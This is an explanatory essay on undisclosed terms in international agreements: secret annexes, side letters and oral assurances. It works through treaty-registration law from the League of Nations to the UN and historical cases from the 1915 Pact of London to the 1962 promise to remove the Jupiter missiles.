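# Secret annexes and undisclosed terms in international agreements on dangerous technologies

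## What counts as an undisclosed term

An undisclosed term is any promise, exemption or agreed interpretation that governments make part of a deal but keep from the public. States attached such terms to alliances and peace settlements long before the nuclear age. They have since attached them to agreements on nuclear weapons, reactors and missiles, and could do the same in agreements on artificial intelligence.

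Suppose two states sign and publish an agreement barring laboratories on their territory from holding more than five kilograms of plutonium each. Plutonium is a metal used in nuclear weapons. The same afternoon, their foreign ministers sign a letter exempting one laboratory in the first state, and neither government publishes the letter. Anyone who reads only the published agreement will wrongly believe that the limit covers every laboratory in both states. The exemption is an undisclosed term, and it could have taken several other forms.

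A secret annex is an unpublished document attached to an agreement. A side letter is a separate letter, or exchange of letters, that adds to the main text or interprets it. Governments publish many side letters, so a side letter is not necessarily secret. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) describes the usual procedure, in which each government holds the letter that the other has signed, and the reply repeats the wording of the offer. Governments like this method because it is fast and sometimes because it lets them avoid a vote in the legislature.

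The negotiators might instead have written the exemption into the record of their last meeting and signed that record, which diplomats call an agreed minute, or in older usage a procès-verbal. They could also have reached an interpretive understanding about a word in the main text. If the ministers agree that "laboratory" means a civilian laboratory, the ceiling no longer covers a military site, even though no document mentions the site. Or one minister could give the other a spoken assurance that her government will not object to the site.

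All of these accompany a main text. The legal historian Megan Donaldson uses "ancillary texts" for papers that form a package with a primary text, even when their exact relation to it is unclear (Donaldson (2017), in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*). Some deals have no public part, and their contents also count as undisclosed terms. Partly published deals are awkward because people rely on the published part.

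### Treaties, non-binding instruments and ratification

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The 1969 Vienna Convention, which codifies the law of treaties, allows a treaty to consist of two or more related documents. The published plutonium agreement and the unpublished letter may therefore be a single treaty. A treaty also needs parties with the power to make one and an intention to create legal rights and duties. A spoken promise falls outside the Convention's definition, but it can be just as binding if the speakers meant it to be. The United Nations gives the example of a promise from one foreign minister to another.

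The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in US law than in international law. Under the US Constitution, a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents conclude many other binding agreements, called executive agreements, without that vote, and these are also treaties under international law.

In a non-binding instrument, states make political commitments without creating duties under international law. In June 2026, the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the expert body that helps the United Nations codify international law, proposed defining such an instrument more exactly, as a written agreement that does not, as such, create rights or obligations or have other binding effects under international law. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, by the committee's chair, Fife (2026), explains that whether a text is binding depends on the participants'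 common intention, which lawyers must look for case by case. A clause declaring the text non-binding is "normally sufficient" evidence, but it is not conclusive, since other provisions may contradict it. The committee discussed texts that disclaim legal force in one clause and provide for dispute settlement in another.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty, often given well after signing. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Memoranda of understanding, which are less formal texts often used for technical detail, typically are not ratified. In the plutonium example, a parliament could debate and approve the ceiling without ever hearing of the letter. Ratifying a treaty normally also ratifies any protocol of signature, a subsidiary paper on interpretation or technical points.

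### Four questions for sorting cases

A general verdict on undisclosed terms is worth little, because the cases differ too much. Four questions separate them:

1. Is the existence of the term secret, or only its content?
2. From whom do the governments hide it: the public, the legislature, other parties to the agreement, inspectors, or their own officials?
3. Does it add a duty, remove one or fix the meaning of one?
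4. Is it binding?

If the plutonium agreement refers to "exemptions listed in a confidential annex", readers know that the annex exists. Legislators can demand a briefing, and a third state can decline to join until it has seen the list. A letter that no public document mentions gives outsiders no such notice. The 1916 treaty that brought Romania into the First World War, for example, required the parties to keep the whole arrangement secret. In intermediate cases, outsiders know roughly how many agreements exist but little else. The law professor Ashley Deeks estimates in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017) that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year, and probably many more that are only politically binding.

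A term hidden from the public is usually hidden from others too, sometimes including parliament. In 1920 the British Treasury worried about how the new rules on registering treaties would affect arrangements "not even published to our own Parliament", a phrase Donaldson found in the archives. *Whitehall's missing list* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) points out that Britain must now publish its treaties but need not publish memoranda of understanding or other non-binding texts. Other parties to an agreement may also be unaware of a term. If a third state joins the plutonium agreement without learning of the letter, it accepts a ceiling that its partners have already loosened between themselves. The law of treaties lets some parties vary a treaty among themselves where the text does not address the point, but only if they respect the treaty's purpose and do not affect the other parties' rights.

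Inspectors do much of the verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. An inspector who does not know about the exempt laboratory may report a violation where the two governments see none. If the inspector knows about the laboratory but is not allowed to tell the other parties, he or she must withhold relevant information from governments that rely on the inspection.

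A government can also lose track of its own promises. When asked which departments had signed memoranda of understanding with other countries since 2010, the British government replied that it keeps no central record of them and leaves the filing to the lead department (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*). A minister may therefore be unaware of a commitment that a colleague made, even if nobody meant to conceal it. Azaria, in *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* (2018), also acknowledges that some treaties stay unpublished only because governments lack the staff to publish them.

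A term's effect on the agreement matters at least as much as who knows about it. The laboratory letter removes a duty that the public thinks exists. Other terms add a duty, as when Qatar secretly agreed with its Gulf neighbours in 2013 and 2014 to limit its support for hostile groups inside their territory. A hidden exemption makes the agreement weaker than it looks and a hidden duty makes it stricter, so a critic of the first may not object to the second. Agreed readings are harder to classify because they can either remove duties or add them. Reading "laboratory" as "civilian laboratory", for example, has the same effect as exempting every military site. The sensible test is to compare what each state may do under the public wording with what it may do under the private reading.

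Azaria shows that an unpublished treaty has the same legal force as a published one, and that lawyers can take even a non-binding private understanding into account when they interpret a public treaty. A document's form does not by itself decide whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated minutes that Qatar and Bahrain had signed in 1990 as an international agreement, although Bahrain denied that they were one. In 2012 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a document entitled "Agreed Minutes" was not an agreement between Bangladesh and Myanmar on their sea boundary. In 2017 the International Court found a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia to be a treaty, partly because it had a clause bringing it into force on signature. Judges look at the actual terms and the circumstances in which officials drew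 them up, but outsiders usually have neither when a term is undisclosed.

### The secret treaties of the First World War

Much of the modern suspicion of undisclosed terms goes back to the First World War. Deeks recounts that governments used secret treaties to lure other states into the war, to divide the spoils in advance and to make commitments that contradicted their public statements. Before Italy would declare war on Austria-Hungary, it required Britain and France to recognise, in the Pact of London of April 1915, its claim to the Austrian Tyrol, to provinces at the head of the Adriatic and to islands and ports on the Dalmatian coast. Robert Lansing, US secretary of state from 1915 to 1920, describes the bargain in his memoir *The Peace Negotiations* (1921). Romania obtained promises of territory in 1916.

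After taking power in Russia in November 1917, the Bolsheviks published the tsarist government's copies of secret agreements, embarrassing Russia's allies. On 8 January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson announced his Fourteen Points, a programme for the peace. The first called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", with no private international understandings afterwards.

The founders of the League of Nations turned this into a procedure called registration, in which member states deposit their treaties with the organisation's secretariat, which publishes them. Donaldson traces the rule to three Americans. David Hunter Miller, a legal adviser at the peace conference, proposed that treaties be public. Lansing added registration, and Wilson added the penalty that no treaty would bind until its parties had registered it. The United Nations Charter of 1945 kept compulsory registration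 with a milder penalty.

### Confidential negotiation

Wilson's phrase "openly arrived at" seems to condemn private bargaining as well as private results, but he soon denied that he had meant this. In June 1918, as the Senate rejected a proposal for the public discussion of treaties, he wrote to the senators that negotiations should proceed without undue publicity, but that governments should publish the completed treaties. The Dominion, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the letter in *Secret Diplomacy* (1918).

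The right way to sort cases is to distinguish the method of negotiation from its result. E-International Relations' *Secret Diplomacy and the "Dirty Hand" Problem* uses "secret diplomacy" for the method of negotiating without public scrutiny, whereas an undisclosed term is a result. Governments can negotiate in private for a year and leave no undisclosed term if they publish everything they agreed.

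The Paris peace conference of 1919 was nearly a case of undisclosed terms, but the secrecy was in the negotiations, and the treaty with Germany was public. Four heads of government settled the main questions behind closed doors. Delegates of the smaller allied states received only a summary of the treaty, the day before the Germans received the full text. Robert Lansing, one of the American commissioners, had to pick up news of the League negotiations from foreign delegates because Wilson told him so little. He thought the method ruinous. In his view, private interviews had encouraged the Italians to expect the port of Fiume, and when Wilson publicly refused it, the Italian leaders walked out. Lansing had fallen out with Wilson over these habits, so his memoir is not neutral, but the harm he describes is plausible, and it came from the way the leaders negotiated.

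An undisclosed term is therefore a commitment that remains hidden after publication. Minutes that show only how the parties reached their text don't contain one, and governments may have good reason to keep them closed. But if the minutes record a promise that one side still expects the other to keep, that promise is an undisclosed term.

### Hard cases

Suppose two states publish an agreement that sets a ceiling on plutonium "at the level specified in the annex" but withhold the annex. Outsiders know that a limit exists but cannot tell whether it is strict or so generous that it changes nothing. The number is an undisclosed term because it is part of what the states promised. The amount of plutonium that a laboratory reports to inspectors is evidence about whether a state is keeping its promise, so it is not a term, even if it is kept in the same classified file as the ceiling. An agreement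 can keep such reports confidential and still have no undisclosed terms.

A term can become widely known while a government that agreed to it still denies it. When Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact in August 1939, a secret protocol divided the countries between them into spheres of influence. The United States published the text from captured German files in 1948, but Soviet governments kept denying the protocol's existence until 1989. Although historians had long known of it, the denial still mattered to people in the Baltic states, which the protocol had placed in one sphere or the other, because they could not argue with Moscow about the consequences of a document that Moscow would not acknowledge. It seems best to count a term as undisclosed until the governments that agreed to it acknowledge it, and to record separately how much outsiders have learned. This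 stretches the ordinary meaning of "undisclosed", and someone interested only in what the public knew would count the protocol as disclosed from 1948.

The hardest case is an assurance that one government gives and another relies on. A unilateral statement can create obligations. Egypt's 1957 declaration on the running of the Suez Canal counted as an international engagement, and the United Nations registered it. Egypt made that declaration in public, whereas Japan's promise at Paris in 1919 had no such record. China and Japan both claimed the rights that Germany had held in the Chinese province of Shantung, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France awarded them to Japan. In return, by Lansing's account in *The Peace Negotiations*, the Japanese delegates withdrew a threat not to sign the treaty, agreed not to press for a clause on racial equality, and promised orally to restore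 certain rights of sovereignty to China in the near future. The published treaty included the award, but the promise to restore China's rights was never confirmed in writing or by a formal public declaration.

That promise is an undisclosed term on any useful definition, because it was part of what Japan gave in return for the award. Whether it was legally binding is much less clear, and would depend on what the delegates intended when they spoke. A one-sided assurance falls within the definition when one government conveys it to another as part of a bargain. If Japan's delegates had merely planned to hand the rights back and had told no one, China's supporters at the conference might have guessed the plan and hoped for it, but there would have been no term to disclose.

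## The duty to publish treaties and the legal force of unpublished terms

Members of the United Nations must register every treaty they make. A government that withholds an annex from registration breaks this duty, but the annex still binds it. Under the League of Nations, a treaty was not binding until it was registered, and the UN's founders chose a milder rule because they knew the problems this had caused.

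Article 18 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, contained Wilson's rule that no treaty would bind until its parties had registered it. The rule covered every "treaty or international engagement" that a member made. In May 1920 the League's Council approved instructions for applying the article, which open the first volume of the League's *Treaty Series* (1920). Governments were to register any act by which they intended to create legal obligations, deposit a complete copy with all attached declarations and protocols, and confirm that it contained everything they had agreed. On this reading a secret annex had no legal force, a position that France and Belgium tested within four months.

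### The Franco-Belgian accord of 1920

On 7 September 1920, Marshal Foch of France and the chiefs of staff of the French and Belgian armies signed an accord on joint defence against Germany. Its existence was already public. Four days earlier, the Auckland Star (1920) had reported that a convention had been signed and that its terms were undisclosed.

The two governments approved the accord in letters of 10 and 15 September. *Das internationale Statut Belgiens* (Hymans, 1933), a speech Hymans gave to the Belgian parliament as foreign minister in 1931, reproduces both. Each letter describes the accord's purpose as strengthening the Covenant's guarantees of peace and reserves the state's right to judge whether "the eventuality" for which the generals had planned has arisen. Neither explains what the eventuality is. On 2 November the Belgian prime minister, Léon Delacroix, sent the letters to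 the League, citing Article 18. The Secretariat, which never received the accord itself, registered them two days later.

The Council's instructions called for complete texts, so the Secretariat could have refused. Internal correspondence that Donaldson found shows that Eric Drummond, the League's secretary-general, concluded that he had to rely on the "pledged word" of France and Belgium that the accord contained nothing contrary to the Covenant. He and Dionisio Anzilotti, the Italian jurist who advised him, did not believe that members had an unconditional duty to register treaties. The French version of Article 18 allowed this view because it stressed the Secretariat's duty to register rather than the members' duty. Drummond thought that an unregistered treaty lay outside the League's knowledge and bound its parties only while both felt bound. On this view, a member could keep a treaty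 secret if it gave up the treaty's legal force. Donaldson points out that the Secretariat also had an institutional reason to read the article narrowly, because it wanted to avoid a confrontation with powerful members that it would visibly lose.

Members of the British parliament saw the problem at once. Hansard (1920), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that Major Barnes asked on 15 November whether sending the letters without the text amounted to registration. Bonar Law replied for the government that this was for the League to judge. Two years later, according to Hansard (1922), another minister denied that Article 18 made unregistered agreements invalid and said its exact interpretation was "still in dispute". By 1930 the government had changed its mind. In a written answer in Hansard (1930), it said it was evident that a secret engagement attached to a registered two-party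 treaty could not be held binding if either party disputed its validity.

The 1930 answer shows a weakness in the League's sanction, which helped only a party that wanted to escape its promise. As long as France and Belgium both meant to honour the accord, neither had reason to question whether it was legally binding, and outsiders gained nothing from the sanction.

### Moving the substance into "technical" papers

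The lawyers split a deal into two parts. Ministers exchanged short diplomatic letters that could be registered, and soldiers signed a "military" document that contained the substance. In 1931 Hymans still relied on this split to argue that the accord was not an alliance, because neither the king nor parliament had approved it. Under the Belgian constitution, the king made treaties of alliance, and parliament had to approve any treaty that burdened the state. His argument is nearly circular, since the government itself had chosen the form that kept the accord away from both.

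France used the same method with Poland in February 1921, pairing a political agreement with a secret military accord that only military delegates signed. According to an internal French note of January 1922, which Donaldson quotes, the accord also had articles "of a genuinely political character", because they determined when the two countries had to cooperate. The accord's form was designed to look like something less than a treaty, but French officials expected Poland to treat it as one and demanded that it carry out the clauses "strictly and without delay".

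In 1927 the British Treasury opposed registering an agreement with Uruguay about requisitioned German ships, calling it an "executive arrangement" rather than a treaty. A Foreign Office official admitted that there must be many such agreements that his department had not registered and "in some cases have not seen". Six years later Eric Beckett, a Foreign Office legal adviser, rejected the distinction. He thought the test was whether the parties intended to create legal obligations, whatever form the agreement took.

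Deeks (2018), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson*, gives the lawyers some credit for pushing their governments towards registration and, where politics made that impossible, for limiting the breach. The Franco-Belgian letters partly support this view because they put the accord's existence on the public record, but they also allowed the accord to pass for a registered treaty. The Spectator's *The Alleged Secret Treaty* (1929) assured readers that France and Belgium had duly submitted the convention to the League, although they had submitted only the letters.

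The Spectator was responding to a Dutch newspaper that had printed what it presented as the accord, together with alarming "interpretations" from 1927. The story caused a stir in the Netherlands and Germany. The governments called the document a forgery, but nobody could compare it with the real text while they kept that secret. Hymans later acknowledged that the incomplete wording of the letters may have encouraged the belief in secret political clauses. He said the accord covered only an unprovoked German attack. Delacroix had told both the Belgian Senate and the League so, but the registered letters did not mention this limit, so the secrecy hid the clause most likely to reassure neighbouring countries.

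### From "not binding" to "may not invoke"

In 1921 the League asked a committee of five jurists, including the legal advisers to the British, French and Belgian foreign ministries, to study Article 18. They concluded that a treaty exists from the moment the parties consent, and that neither party can then withdraw from it alone. Article 18 merely suspended the duty to perform the treaty until it was registered. They proposed a milder penalty, under which nobody could invoke an unregistered treaty before the League's Council, its Assembly, the Permanent Court of International Justice or any other League body. The Manchester Guardian called this proposal a threat to the League. Supporters of Article 18 persuaded the Assembly to postpone the change in 1921 and again in 1922, so the strict wording remained, though it was not followed in practice. Donaldson notes that the Permanent Court decided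 at least two cases involving unregistered treaties, although the League knew those texts well.

The UN Charter adopted the milder penalty in 1945. Article 102 requires members to register every treaty and international agreement "as soon as possible". No party to an unregistered treaty or agreement may invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

The change matters most to a government whose partner wants to back out. Under Article 18, the partner could cite the missing registration to treat the promise as void, or at least suspended. Under Article 102, the promise remains binding, and the injured government loses only the ability to invoke it before UN bodies. It may regain that ability by registering late, because the Charter sets no fixed deadline. Governments often register treaties after long delays, and Donaldson suspects that some finally do so because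 they expect to need the treaty before a UN body. The penalty matters little to states that would never take a secret promise to the International Court.

Donaldson estimates, very roughly, that about half of all treaties are registered, and she attributes much of the shortfall to overstretched ministries. The German jurist Wilhelm Karl Geck suggested that the softer penalty might have weakened the duty to register, but the League's harsher rule had not produced full compliance either.

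Article 80 of the Vienna Convention also requires states that have joined the Convention to send their treaties to the UN Secretariat after entry into force, for registration or, where Article 102 of the UN Charter does not apply, for a parallel procedure called filing and recording. The article has no penalty of its own. A state that ignores it breaches international law, but the hidden treaty remains valid.

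### The agreements withdrawn over confidential annexes

Sometime between 1989 and 1994, a UN member submitted several agreements for registration without their annexes. The UN's record of practice describes the case but does not name the state. The Secretariat postponed registration and asked about the annexes because they were integral parts of the agreements. The government replied that the annexes were confidential and withdrew its request for registration.

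The Secretariat had no power to do more, because neither Article 102 nor the regulations under it deal with withdrawal. The Secretariat reminded the government that members must register every agreement as soon as possible, and said it assumed that the withdrawal was temporary and that the government would resubmit. The record does not mention a resubmission.

The UN Secretariat was stricter than the League's had been in 1920, and the public learned less as a result. The League accepted the Franco-Belgian letters and so at least disclosed that an accord existed. The UN insisted on complete texts, which kept the main agreements off the register along with the annexes. But registering the main texts alone might have misled readers into thinking they were the whole agreement. A public notice that an annex was missing would have avoided both problems, but the regulations require the registering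 state to certify that its copy is complete.

In this case the Secretariat at least knew that annexes existed. It cannot find an annex that nobody mentions. In 1993 Saudi Arabia submitted a 1974 boundary agreement with the United Arab Emirates, and one of the parties objected that the attached map was not the one the agreement referred to. The Secretariat answered that it relies on the documents it receives and does not question their accuracy. Later that year a third state protested against parts of the agreement and asked the Secretariat to register its letter. The Secretariat declined because only parties may add to a treaty's entry, so a state that suspects two others of hiding an annex cannot record its suspicion there.

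### What a secret treaty can do

Azaria considers each legal effect of a secret treaty separately. Her conclusions apply to the states that made the treaty, but they change when another state is involved. In the earlier example of the plutonium agreement between states A and B, the exempt laboratory is in A, and a third state, C, joins the published agreement without having seen the letter.

The letter binds A and B. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty does not require publicity, and the Convention does not list secrecy as a ground for invalidity. When Qatar and Bahrain disputed the status of their 1990 minutes, the International Court of Justice held that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not affect its validity. A could not easily escape its obligations by showing that its minister had bypassed parliament. Article 46 of the Convention allows a state to disown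 its consent only if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may make treaties. In a 2002 case between Cameroon and Nigeria, the Court held that states have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in other countries, and that Nigeria's limits on its head of state's power to sign treaties were not manifest.

The letter cannot reduce C's rights, so A still owes C full compliance with the ceiling. The exempt laboratory is therefore lawful between A and B but breaches A's obligation to C. If A and B hid the letter to get C to join, C could also argue that fraud induced its consent, a ground for invalidity under the Convention.

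A secret treaty can be void because of its content, though not because it is secret. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel recorded a secret plan for military action against Egypt in the Protocol of Sèvres. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, written later, voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart, such as the ban on aggression. Donaldson suggests that some pacts of this kind might be void from the start, but says this remains controversial.

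A secret text can also change what a public one means. In August 1939 Britain and Poland published a promise to help each other against aggression by a "European power". A secret protocol, which the parties made an integral part of the agreement, specified that this meant Germany. When Soviet troops invaded Poland that September, a reader of the public text alone could have concluded that Britain was obliged to help Poland against the Soviet Union too. Britain did not publish the protocol until 1945.

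Azaria points out that the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation allow for such texts. An interpreter must take account of any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means, even if it is secret or non-binding. Papers that some parties drew up when they concluded the treaty can also count, if the others accepted them as related to it. These conditions protect C, because a private understanding between A and B is not an agreement between all the parties, and C never accepted the letter. Secret interpretations therefore work well in a treaty between two states, but they work badly in a treaty among many unless every party knows of them.

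Suppose B breaks its promise by publicly accusing A over the exempt laboratory. A could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state takes to make another state comply. For example, A might suspend payments it owes B under a trade agreement. According to Azaria, the obligation B broke and the one A suspends may both be secret. A must call on B to comply and notify B of the countermeasure, but it can do both without revealing the letter.

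A would seem to C to be breaking a trade agreement for no reason. A could not retaliate by abandoning the plutonium ceiling, because it also owes C a duty to observe the ceiling, and countermeasures may suspend only duties owed to the state at fault. C could take countermeasures against A over the exempt laboratory, and the letter would give A no defence.

Parties could also take an unregistered treaty to arbitral tribunals, domestic courts and many international courts, because Article 102 bars them only from invoking it before UN organs. Azaria concedes that a government may be reluctant to do so, since a lawsuit could expose the secret. The International Court of Justice has not settled what "invoke" covers. The bar might prevent a party only from basing the Court's jurisdiction on an unregistered treaty, or also from using one to interpret a registered treaty. In several older cases the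 Court referred to unregistered treaties without mentioning Article 102, though those texts were public in some form. In 2017, in its case against Pakistan over the prisoner Kulbhushan Jadhav, India argued that a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before the Court.

C might be able to invoke the letter before the International Court even though the letter's own parties could not. Article 102 restricts only a "party" to the unregistered treaty, so on a literal reading, as Donaldson notes, it does not bar an outsider. The 1921 committee's draft would have barred everyone from invoking an unregistered treaty. C would still need a copy of the letter and a basis for the Court's jurisdiction.

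Donaldson suggests that governments that make secret treaties may be trusting in legal obligation alone, since they give up most of the usual ways to enforce them. Azaria replies that they may equally be trusting in countermeasures and in courts outside the UN. She shows convincingly that the law permits both, but she argues from the rules rather than from examples of states using them to enforce a secret promise, so Donaldson's explanation remains at least as plausible.

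### Why non-binding instruments escape

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires governments to register treaties and international agreements, but not texts that create no legal obligations, however important their contents. The League of Nations applied the same test in 1920, when it asked governments to register acts intended to create legal obligations. Governments that want secrecy without breaking the Charter can therefore write a non-binding memorandum of understanding instead of a treaty. Only national law, such as the US rules on reporting agreements to Congress, can cover such texts.

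The parties mostly decide for themselves whether an agreement is legally binding, and they do not always agree. Britain has often been content to keep defence arrangements non-binding where the United States preferred binding ones. In 2016 the US government's list of treaties in force still included a 1961 exchange of letters with Britain on protecting classified information, but the British government told Donaldson that it does not consider the letters legally binding. The two governments had a duty to register the letters if the American view is right, but not otherwise. France has generally opposed the idea that governments can make commitments to each other that are not legally binding.

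If A and B had put their exemption in a non-binding text, neither could sue over a breach or respond to one with countermeasures. But if the text recorded their private reading of "laboratory", an arbitrator deciding a dispute between A and B would still have to take that reading into account, even though neither government would have had to register the text.

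## Why governments keep terms secret

A government loses little legally by keeping a treaty secret, because the treaty is still binding. The reasons for secrecy vary from case to case. Deeks, who defends the practice with some qualifications, gives five: the content might be classified, the parties might speak frankly only in private, publicity might hurt a partner's pride, the public might object, or the agreement might be of doubtful legality. She thinks only a few of these reasons are problematic.

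### When each reason justifies secrecy

Some commitments fail if outsiders can read them. Deeks gives the example of an agreement to share intelligence that one side collects with a particular classified capability. Secrecy makes sense here if disclosing the term would defeat its purpose. Classifying the term does not show this, because the government that wants the secrecy also decides what to classify. This reason also does not usually cover the whole agreement. It is publicly known that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, but the text of their current agreement is secret. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes a July 2017 lawsuit that obtained some of the alliance's records but not that text.

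Secrecy towards outsiders can also make two governments more open with each other. Russia and the United States, for example, might negotiate about nuclear weapons only if they can discuss the number and nature of those weapons in private. But a hidden term is justified only if the parties also need to keep what they agree secret, and often they don't. Negotiators can compare stockpiles privately and then publish the limit they agree on. The link between privacy and candour is also disputed. The US Supreme Court endorsed it in 1974, in the case that forced President Nixon to surrender the Watergate tapes, but the Federation of American Scientists has published an argument against it.

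A government may keep terms secret because its partner fears that a public commitment would look like a surrender of sovereignty or reveal military weakness. Deferring to the partner is a good reason for secrecy if publicity would cause only embarrassment. The United States has made secret agreements about drone flights with Pakistan and Tunisia, and a government might accept such flights but not want them announced. But that government may fear that its own citizens would object to the flights themselves, in which case the secrecy helps it avoid public opposition.

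Deeks finds it more troubling when governments hide a term because they expect their own public to reject it. This could be defensible in an emergency that leaves no time for persuasion, if officials have good reason to think an informed public would approve and they tell the public afterwards. Otherwise, they are overruling the people they answer to.

Doubtful legality is the worst of the five reasons, because secrecy shuts out the courts, legislators and foreign governments that could establish whether the agreement is legal. Deeks, in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* (2018), suggests a narrow exception in which officials may find it necessary to breach the duty to register a treaty to serve a more important aim of international law, such as protecting an ally. That might excuse a breach of procedure, but it would not excuse the Protocol of Sèvres,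 because the plan itself was illegal.

### Deeks's argument and the agreements nobody can count

Deeks's general defence of secret agreements has four premises:

1. Secret agreements are a normal part of diplomacy, as her estimate of about a dozen binding US ones a year suggests.
2. Governments have a range of reasons for secrecy, most of them respectable.
3. Most of the secret US commitments that have come to light are consistent with the UN Charter. They tend to strengthen self-defence, reduce the chance of armed conflict, or advance human rights and other international law.
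4. The commitments that are still hidden broadly resemble the known ones.

She concludes that secrecy alone is no reason to condemn an agreement and that states should adopt procedures to limit the harm to democracy. She does not assert the fourth premise outright, but a defence of the practice as a whole depends on it.

The evidence for the third premise includes secret terms that require buyers of American weapons to respect the law of armed conflict, and others that regulate the number, types and testing of US and Russian nuclear weapons. Deeks also names exceptions, such as Sèvres and a British-Soviet agreement on returning liberated Soviet citizens. Her standard is lenient because she reads the Charter as the United States traditionally has. A government with a broad view of self-defence will find that its drone agreements meet it. Sam Halabi praised her article in a review for Jotwell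 (2018) but wrote that such agreements had expanded extrajudicial killing. The standard also concerns only the content of an agreement, not the failure to register it.

The main objection is to the fourth premise. Researchers can study only the agreements that somebody leaked, declassified or announced, and these are not a random sample. Deeks acknowledges that many secret commitments may never become public, and that some of them may help states violate the Charter. She adds that American cases are over-represented, because the United States probably makes more secret agreements than other states and has an active press. Governments presumably guard their worst agreements most closely, which would make the known ones better than average, but leakers and reporters look for scandal, which would have the opposite effect. Even less sensitive agreements are hard to count. *The Rise of Nonbinding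 International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) presented the first empirical study of non-binding US agreements, using two new databases with more than 3,000 of them.

One of Deeks's arguments does not depend on her sample. Officials know that a secret text may leak or that a partner may change its mind, so they have reason to keep it lawful. Foreign ministry lawyers also usually help draft the text, and their training inclines them to comply with the law. These pressures are weakest when a few trusted people make a spoken promise, which needs no drafting and leaves little to leak. Her survey shows that secrecy does not always signal wrongdoing, but it cannot establish what share of secret agreements are harmless.

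### The argument from publicity

An agreement can satisfy the UN Charter and still deceive the citizens in whose name a government made it. The philosopher Immanuel Kant made the classic objection on their behalf in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under its first article, a peace settlement is invalid if it secretly reserves issues for a future war. An appendix gives a more general test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. A government can apply the test by imagining that it announces its principle. If the announcement would defeat the government's purpose because everyone would then resist, the principle is unjust.

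The exempt plutonium laboratory fails this test, because two governments could hardly announce that they will promise their neighbours a ceiling and privately exempt themselves from it. In other cases, the result depends on how broadly one states the principle. A government can announce that it tries to break codes, and most countries with intelligence services do roughly that, but it cannot announce which of a rival's codes it has broken.

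Later writers on democracy used this difference to justify some secrets. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a secret policy can be legitimate if the decision to allow the secrecy is itself public. Citizens consent to a rule about what officials may hide and don't need to see everything hidden under it. Halabi makes a similar point about intelligence-sharing agreements, which trouble him less because they rest on secrecy laws the participating countries already have.

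This is a good reply to Kant only if the rule is specific, because a rule that lets officials hide whatever they think best gives the public nothing to consent to. The rule should at least specify who may keep what from whom, and for how long, and someone outside the small circle of negotiators should check that officials follow it. Deeks (2019), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, proposes that officials regularly give reasons for classified decisions inside the executive branch. That would probably improve the decisions, but explaining them only to colleagues does not make officials accountable to the public. Voters also need to see old secrets eventually to judge whether the rule works.

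### The promise to remove the Jupiter missiles

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and imposed a naval blockade. The United States had its own Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy, within range of Moscow. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested he would withdraw his missiles in return for a US pledge not to invade Cuba. The next morning he also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey. That afternoon an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba, and pressure on Kennedy to attack grew.

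Kennedy accepted the first offer in a formal letter and answered the second by word of mouth. He sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported the conversation that night. Robert Kennedy told him that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if Turkey was the only obstacle, but that the government would need four to five months to withdraw the bases and the president could say nothing about it in public. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October. He also tried to confirm the Turkish promise in a private letter, which Robert Kennedy handed back on 30 October. According to Dobrynin's telegram of that day, Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" but refused to put it in writing.

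American participants long denied that this was a bargain. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has collected their accounts. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described the message as only information about missiles that were "coming out in any event". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it. But Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal". The diary and Dobrynin's cables are stronger evidence than the later denials. Khrushchev asked for the removal, received a promise of it, and withdrew his own missiles, which makes the promise an undisclosed term.

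Only nine American officials knew of Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023). They were the Kennedy brothers, Bundy, Rusk, Sorensen, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, George Ball of the State Department and the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson. Nobody told Vice President Lyndon Johnson, although he was on the committee that advised Kennedy during the crisis.

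Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin two reasons for the secrecy. NATO's council had formally approved the bases, and he said that if the president announced on his own authority that he would remove them, it would "seriously tear apart NATO". Three days later he added that a written record could do "irreparable harm" to his own political career.

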